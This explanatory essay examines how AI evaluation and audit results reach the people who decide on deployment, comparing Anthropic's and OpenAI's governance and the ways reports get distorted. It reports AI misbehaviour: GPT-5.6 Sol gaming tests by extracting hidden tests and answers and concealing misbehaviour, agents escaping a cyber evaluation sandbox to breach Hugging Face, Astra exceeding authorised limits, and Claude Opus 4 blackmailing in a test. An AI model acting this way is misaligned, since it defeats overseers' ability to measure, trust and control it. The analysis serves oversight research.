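# How Evaluation Results and Audit Findings Reach the People Who Decide on AI Deployment

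## What is the reporting channel, and when can it be trusted?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and often before their own staff may use them. They test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. Employees run some of the tests and outside organisations run others. Someone then decides whether to train the model further, use it inside the company, release it or hold it back. That person may be an executive, a safety committee member or a board director, and usually hasn't run any of the tests. They receive the results as a score, a summary or a recommendation.

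The reporting channel is the path from a test to the person who decides on deployment. It carries logs, scores, analysis, drafts, summaries and briefings. It also carries the findings of audits, which check whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. The public receives results through a longer version of the same channel. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Decision-makers inside the company can ask for more than the public can, but they still have to judge how much of what the testers found has reached them intact.

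### From a model to a decision

A result passes through eight stages: model version, test run, transcript, score, analysis, written report, briefing, and decision. Some information is lost at every stage, and most of that loss is necessary because nobody can base a decision on a thousand raw transcripts.

The best-known measurement in the field is the "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the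 difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

Developers produce many checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) and keep changing a model after release, so each test score applies to one checkpoint at one setting. For its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. A briefing that reports both results under the name "GPT-5.6" omits the difference in settings.

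For the test run, METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff adjust the setup on a small practice set, then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Information about what the model can or cannot do outside those fields is lost from the reporting channel at this stage.

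Each run produces a transcript, a record of what the model was shown, wrote and did. How complete the transcript is depends on the evaluator's access. The UK's AI Security Institute could read the complete reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, but not the complete reasoning of the older models it used for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the public report that accompanied the release, therefore advises caution about comparisons that rely on the models' reasoning.

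Scoring reduces a transcript to a success or a failure. METR flags suspicious runs by keyword search, by hand and with AI models, and human reviewers decide the flagged cases. The rule for scoring awkward cases, such as refusals, can matter more than the model's answers. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a warning threshold of 80%. The same GPT-5.4 answers scored 65%, below the threshold, when OpenAI made no allowance for refusals, and 83.8%, above it, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

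Analysis turns the scores into a headline figure. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards certain failure on long ones, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the 50% horizon. This single figure hides uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

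The written report leaves out most of the underlying analysis and anything confidential. OpenAI, for instance, wrote an internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards for its Safety Advisory Group and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. The briefing is even shorter and can easily leave out the uncertainty. Uncertainty is also easy to miss on METR's public chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the chart shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a dot at 12 hours, and that readers have to hover over the dot to see the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

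The decision usually places a model in a category. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for biological and cyber risk and below "High" for AI self-improvement. A model that falls just short of a threshold gets the same label as one that falls far short of it.

### Five properties of a sound channel

Some loss is unavoidable, but it matters only when the lost material would have changed the decision. A channel that protects against such loss has five properties.

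1. Authenticity: the result comes from the test and the model it names. This fails when a score from an early checkpoint ends up in the file for the release version.
2. Completeness: every result that bears on the decision arrives. This fails when a team runs six tests and the committee sees the four that went well.
3. Fidelity: the summary means what the data mean. This fails when "we saw no sabotage in these scenarios" turns into "the model does not sabotage".
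4. Timeliness: the finding arrives before the decision and still describes the model in question. This fails when the evaluators' report lands a week after launch.
5. Traceability: a reader can get from any claim back to the raw record. This fails when a briefing quotes a figure and nobody can find the runs behind it.

Timeliness requires more than prompt delivery, because a finding can go out of date after it arrives. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters the system. They want findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Timeliness also conflicts with the other properties. METR's procedure takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check the flagged runs, and a company in a hurry could save days by skipping the checks that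 make the result authentic.

Whether readers can trace a conclusion to its evidence depends on which version of the report they receive. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and estimated the speedup at roughly a factor of two. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Outside readers therefore cannot fully trace those conclusions to their evidence. Brundage and colleagues would give boards and executives the full audit report and outsiders a redacted one. Since the people with the power to stop a release would then have the full report, they should not rely on the redacted version.

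### Distortion, spoofing and weak tests

Reports can fail in different ways that need different fixes. One is distortion, which changes what a finding conveys through selection, framing, omission or delay. This can happen without bad intent, as when an analyst cuts a confidence interval to fit a result on a slide. The underlying record is still true, so anyone who compares the slide with it can find the omission.

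A spoofed record, result or approval is one that is not what it appears to be, such as a score from another model, a test that nobody ran or a sign-off that nobody gave. Comparing the summary with the record doesn't reveal spoofing, because a summary can match a fake record perfectly. A reader needs independent proof of where the record came from, which is much harder to get. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and consider only the highest able to rule out significant deception by the company. They don't think that level is feasible yet.

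Even a reporting channel that passes on results accurately can't correct a poor test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's software tasks are contrived and that its human completion times come from a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real work. METR concedes much of this. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue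 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If Witkin is right about the original tasks, better reporting could not have fixed the old figures, only ensured that METR's caveats reached readers with them.

Cheating by the tested model does not fit neatly under any of these headings. If a model passes by finding the answer key, the record wrongly shows that it solved the task. That is a spoofed result, even though no person forged anything. The test was also weak, since it left the key within reach. Once the evaluator notices, somebody has to decide how to count the run, and that choice can distort the total.

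### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published text. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

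METR then calculated the time horizon from the same runs under three counting rules.

| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating runs matters so much. Take ten runs on tasks that need 20 human hours: three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheats. If the cheats count as failures, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is below 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 60% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If they are excluded, the rate is three out of seven, or 43%. The effect was far larger in METR's data because the dispute affected the long tasks, which are few and determine where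 the curve falls. Excluding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data.

None of the rules is neutral. Counting cheats as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting them as successes credits the model with tricks that may work only in a test. Leaving them out removes evidence where it is scarcest.

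A decision-maker who receives only one number could reach very different conclusions depending on which number it is. An executive who saw only the 11.3-hour figure could reasonably treat the launch as routine, because Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and behind Claude Mythos. The 71-hour figure, nearly two working weeks, would justify more testing before release. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, the climb from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 71 would take about a year and a half, and at twice that pace about nine months, but on this figure it took four months. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working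 years, and an executive who saw it would realise that the measurement had settled very little.

A reading of over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would mean more than two and a half years of progress at the seven-month pace in those four months. Someone who saw only that reading might well stop the release, but they would be acting on an extrapolation. METR's March note describes a suite with no task longer than 30 hours, and METR regards any reading above 16 hours as unreliable.

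METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This is the finding a decision-maker would most want, and it is plausible, but it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's own runs, some of it from the company under evaluation. The trend is also a weak reason to dismiss a result that would matter because it broke the trend.

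The counting rule will matter for other models too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on a benchmark built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A ranking of models by capability could change depending on how scorers count the runs in which a model cheated.

OpenAI summarised METR's evaluation in one paragraph of the system card. The summary included METR's central point, that cheating had made the measurement unreliable, and its conclusion about automated research. OpenAI added its own explanation, that the behaviour may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. It left out the three figures, which is defensible because METR would not endorse them. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that the figures differed by a factor of more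 than twenty, or that METR had also listed concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies. OpenAI did link to the full report, which contains both details.

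## Who decides on deployment, and what are they shown?

The executives who approved GPT-5.6 Sol could ask for far more than the system card's paragraph on METR's tests. OpenAI's safety framework determined what they had to consider and who could overrule them. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which risks it tests for, how it must respond to the results and who decides. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

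These documents set out what the companies promise to do, and outsiders rarely learn whether a particular result reached decision-makers as promised. They give the chief executive the main say at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company's framework normally requires a board vote before a release. The companies differ in who else takes part in the decision and how much staff disagreement reaches the leadership.

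### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's main document for decision-makers is the Risk Report. It covers how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and it must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a new report every three to six months.

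Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft report. Other staff then criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about training and release. The policy contains no rule for what happens if they disagree.

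The chief executive receives the staff's criticism along with the report, which is probably the best feature of this procedure. If a specialist thinks a test was too easy and the drafters don't change the text, the chief executive should still see the objection. Someone could soften the comments by summarising them first, but that would be harder to hide than leaving a doubt out of a draft.

Once the two executives have approved a report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The board normally hears about a decision after the executives have made it. The policy gives directors no explicit power to reverse it, although they could presumably put pressure on the chief executive, as any board can.

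The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. Whether the argument plays a major role is a judgment call, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls on interpretation. The officer is also one of the two people who make the decision, and so has a large say in whether it needs the board's approval.

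Risk Reports also don't accompany each release, so a director who relied on them alone could be reading about a model months after customers started using it. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the officer still has to approve the release. But the policy doesn't require this analysis to go through the same internal criticism, or to go to the board with the critics' comments.

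The rules are lighter for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A Risk Report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by sabotaging the company's work or by automating AI research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. If such a model goes into use between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising the added risk to publish an analysis, and the next Risk Report must review whether the decision to deploy the model was reasonable. This review can improve later decisions, but it comes after a model capable of sabotaging research would have had weeks in which to do so.

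### What survived the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 but kept most of the roles and procedures. The policy already had a Responsible Scaling Officer before the rewrite, and it has included internal criticism of risk assessments since the October 2024 version. Williams and Freund list the anonymous channel for reporting violations and the yearly outside check on procedure among the commitments Anthropic maintains.

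A bad result now constrains the executives who receive it less than it did under the old policy. That policy required a specified set of safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Now the executives weigh risks against benefits and explain their reasoning. Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

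The old thresholds were already proving hard to apply. In the policy's public log, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and no longer required a full safety case at the lower level.

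Anthropic's main defence is that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. Its other defence, as Williams and Freund relay it, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a problem with any rule that attaches a heavy penalty to a finding, because the people who make the finding work for the company that is penalised. Removing the penalty should make it easier for them to be candid, but it also means that a candid and alarming report can lead to the same decision as a reassuring one.

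Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and warmed to it, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also had an escape clause that applied if competitors didn't match Anthropic's safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, even if many readers took them as binding. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more, for instance by requiring the board's approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. That requirement would have placed little burden on Anthropic and settled who decides when the board votes.

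The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more critical. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, but the institute still wants it to reverse its retreat on pausing and to replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Numerical thresholds would leave executives less room to argue about what a result means, though METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a number can depend heavily on how someone counted.

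Anthropic has changed the policy several times since February. In April, it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust to approve the choice of reviewer. In July, it stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that version to at least 200 employees, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Many people might still notice a missing result, provided that some of the 200 worked on the tests.

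### OpenAI's advisers and the executive who decides

OpenAI separates advising from deciding more sharply. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The framework covers dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and compile a Capabilities Report with the scores and any observations that should affect how the group reads them. The group then decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has reached either level, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that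 each protection works, the risk that remains and any notable limits of the information. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the protections fall short and propose stronger ones.

The group sends all of its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks. That person makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group taking part, since OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

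The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. The argument for this is that the person who answers for OpenAI's revenue can accept a risk that the company's own specialists consider too high. An advantage of the current arrangement is that a single decision-maker can't blame a committee for a bad release. Even if OpenAI followed the recommendation, leadership would still choose the members and could decline to reappoint them after a year, so members with a veto would need some protection.

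The same framework covers some internal deployment. It applies to an agent (a model that takes actions on its own) that is a big enough advance in capability, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model with High cyber capability needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, and a Critical model needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless tells OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use "rather than after", which suggests that its panel found OpenAI less strict in practice than the framework requires.

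OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. For decisions on deployment, it refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, calls the new document a watered-down version of the older one and suggests that OpenAI may be less committed to whatever it left out. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. These accounts can both be true, since OpenAI may well intend to follow the stricter rules even though it faces legal penalties only for breaking the narrower ones.

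The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership, but the Preparedness Framework gives it a modest role. The committee has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary. The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this with conditions. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which actions this right covers. As of September 2026, the company hadn't updated the framework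 to mention these changes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | In-house specialists | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who reviews it | Other staff and usually some outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule them | Nobody named, but the board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is central | The board, and its safety committee can halt a release |
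| What the board sees, and when | Decision, Risk Report and staff feedback, promptly after approval | Whatever the committee asks for, with no fixed timetable |
| Internal deployment | Reports cover only models with significantly greater risks, sometimes after use begins | Covers major new agents, with extra safeguards for High cyber and all Critical models |

### Has OpenAI's committee used its power?

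The best evidence that the committee has held up models comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, and the model was delayed until it got an answer. Kolter said he had met no pushback.

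Kolter's sworn testimony describes actual decisions, so it is better evidence than anything in a framework. It also suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, which the framework permits but doesn't require. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones because they show directors sending back an incomplete file. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or over what finding, so outsiders can't judge whether the committee caught something that the Safety Advisory Group had missed.

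Two months later, in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the earlier warnings. In May, a team noticed agents from separate test environments communicating on an improvised message board but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

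The critics complain that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation, but that does not show what the committee knew in May and June. If the warnings reached the committee, it is now overseeing an investigation that partly concerns its own conduct.

Quite possibly, the warnings never reached the committee and nobody broke a reporting rule. OpenAI's framework calls for reports when the company is about to deploy a model, or at checkpoints it selects during development. The decision to restart an evaluation on 7 July was neither. Under the framework, an engineer could make that decision without producing a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group or the committee to read, so formal reporting starts too late for dangers that arise during testing.

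Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee could have handled the warnings if it had received them. Its members are part-time directors, and the groups found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit has hired people for its grantmaking but had no chief executive when the report came out. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board alone, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second. The other directors sat on both boards, so they had to judge the company's safety decisions while also helping to run its business.

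Some of this rests on a lack of public evidence, and the committee may have support that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The authors are also campaigners who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. But they credit OpenAI where they see reason to, and they take Kolter's testimony as a sign that the company is honouring the committee's power to halt releases.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

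Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its Frontier Safety Framework, along with the risks of manipulation and of models pursuing their own aims. The Future of Life Institute counts this as progress but finds it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. It recommends a clear line of authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The lack of a named decision-maker is a problem for reporting as well as accountability. If a company hasn't settled who can stop a release, a warning can pass through several committees that each assume another will act. A tester at OpenAI with an alarming result can at least look up which group should receive it and who has to respond.

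Meta has published more detail on how it identifies risks, and rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute still asks Meta for measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether it follows its own framework. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Such an agreement could discourage people who know that a summary is wrong from saying so.

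The most basic failure is at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which fell from fourth place to seventh in the index. The institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a deployment decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Even an accurate report might change nothing there, because no rule requires anyone to act on it. The index doesn't grade Microsoft, so it offers no comparable verdict on Microsoft's procedure.

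| | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The panel worked from public material and a company survey, which all of these companies except xAI answered. A poor grade can therefore reflect either a poor procedure or an unpublished one. The index is also not wholly independent of OpenAI's other critics, since one of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose staff helped to write *Not For Private Gain*. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to the criticisms of who holds authority. Anthropic comes closest, arguing in its own policy that the world could be less safe if it alone paused. That addresses the demand to restore the pause, but not the vagueness of the thresholds.

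### The two Astra decisions

Test results recently changed OpenAI's plans for its Astra models. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. The tests had taken place over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before. A sufficiently alarming finding can evidently go from test to public announcement in less than a week.

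If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and began work on a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August and then formally classed Astra as Critical. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI did both before publishing the new version. The company had listed protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but the critics argue that it was improvising them under pressure. Their concern is reasonable, because the planned launch date can influence a standard that a company writes while a model is awaiting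 release.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal story of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

The finding and the decision are public, but how the finding reached the people who made the decision is not. Under the Preparedness Framework, the result should have gone to the Safety Advisory Group and then to leadership. But staying within authorised limits isn't one of the three abilities that the framework tracks, so the result would not obviously have appeared in a Capabilities Report. It could have appeared in a Safeguards Report, where OpenAI may argue that a model is safe because it follows instructions, an argument this result would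 have undercut. Leadership could also have acted without waiting for a recommendation. The decision can't be one of the two delays that Kolter described, because he testified in May. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether his committee asked for the decision, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards.

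## How do results become more favourable on their way up?

OpenAI's leadership heard about GPT-6.1 Astra's failures in time to drop the October release, but bad results don't always reach executives intact. They can become more favourable along the way without anyone lying. A team might report its best run, or managers might trust a chart over a colleague's unease. Someone might repeat that a committee approved a release without checking what the committee approved. People who know about a problem might put off mentioning it, or mention it so gently that nobody notices.

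### Choosing which run to report

Suppose a model can solve exactly half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a team tests it on 100 of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. If the team runs this test ten times on the same model, with fresh tasks each time, the scores will differ by chance. When ten independent scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value and the lowest is equally far below it. The best of the ten therefore averages about 58% and the worst about 42%.

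A high score makes the company look good on a coding benchmark that customers read as a measure of quality, but on a test of dangerous abilities a low score does. Suppose the company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more on such a test. This model, with its true score of 50%, needs them, and a single run would wrongly clear it only about 14% of the time. If the team makes ten runs and reports the lowest score, the chance of wrongly clearing it rises to about 77%. The reported score would still be genuine, and anyone who traced it back would find a real transcript behind every task. Readers could detect the selection only if they knew the number of runs, so a score reported without that number is hard to interpret.

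Repeated runs on the same tasks vary less than this, because a model tends to solve the same ones each time. On METR's mid-length tasks, for example, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third. If a model attempted 100 tasks like those, with even odds on each of the remaining third, the standard error would be about 2.9 points and the best of ten runs would average about 54%.

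But real teams also try different prompts, scaffolds, reasoning settings and checkpoints, and some of these really are better than others, so differences in score are not all luck. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should look for the setup that gets the best performance. The score becomes misleading when the report leaves out the setup, or when no user will ever have that setup.

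Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case. Meta released two versions of the model in April 2025. Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that LMArena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between pairs of answers, put "a version" of the larger one, Llama 4 Maverick, at the top of its open-source ranking. The ranked version was experimental and tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned. The model people could download was different, and developers soon found that it performed worse than the ranking suggested.

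In Meta's first explanations, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at the company, denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the difficulty of reproducing its results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta itself later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

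Al-Dahle's denial about test questions doesn't contradict LeCun, since training on the answers and swapping models between tests are separate offences. The explanation about cloud services looks weaker now, because the scores came from a model that Meta had never released, so users could not have got them even if the cloud services had worked perfectly.

Swapping models between tests is worse than reporting only the best run. The best of ten runs is partly luck, but it still describes a real model. When a table takes its maths score from one model and its chat score from another, a decision-maker can't correct for the swap by being a bit more sceptical, because no single model got both scores. They need proof of which model produced each score.

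LeCun is an imperfect witness. He says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was probably passing on what colleagues had told him. He was also about to start a competing company and thinks language models are a dead end. Meta's admission supports his main point, but he is the only source for what happened inside the company afterwards. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he says that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

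If that is right, Zuckerberg may have launched the model without knowing how his staff had produced the figures, in which case the scores misled the company's chief executive as well as the public. But LeCun's remarks are also consistent with Zuckerberg having known and being angry about the embarrassment.

### Testing until the model passes

Selection also happens over time. Developers test successive snapshots of a model during training, use the results to guide more training, and release a snapshot that does well. The released model is bound to have passed most of the tests, because the developer would otherwise have kept training. Critics argue that a pass under these conditions is much less informative to a decision-maker than it seems.

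Suppose a dangerously flawed model has a one-in-ten chance of passing a test. A pass on a single attempt would be reassuring. But if a company tests ten snapshots, all still flawed and each with an independent one-in-ten chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. An executive who hears only that "the release candidate passed" can't tell whether the company tested one snapshot or ten.

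Training between tests is meant to fix the flaw, and often it does. But it may instead improve the model's behaviour only in the situations that the tests cover, and the score would be the same in either case.

The objection came up over Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic tested at many points during training before its release in May 2025. Anthropic researchers replied that they had mainly searched for new inputs that would bring out bad behaviour, rather than using a fixed list of questions that the model could learn. They also said they hadn't trained very hard against the assessment. For instance, when the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, they decided not to train it on similar scenarios because they didn't understand the behaviour and considered such training too narrow a fix.

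This is a good answer for that model, but the problem largely remains. As one of the researchers accepted, a company could still train until its best searches stopped finding anything. Keeping some tests back for the final model would help until the model fails one and the company retrains in response, which makes that test part of the training process too. Decision-makers should therefore ask how many earlier snapshots failed and what the developers changed before this one passed.

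### When the doubts have no number

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The decision-makers had seen both the good results and the doubts, and gave too much weight to the good results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

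OpenAI checked such updates with automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and with safety tests that could block a release. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

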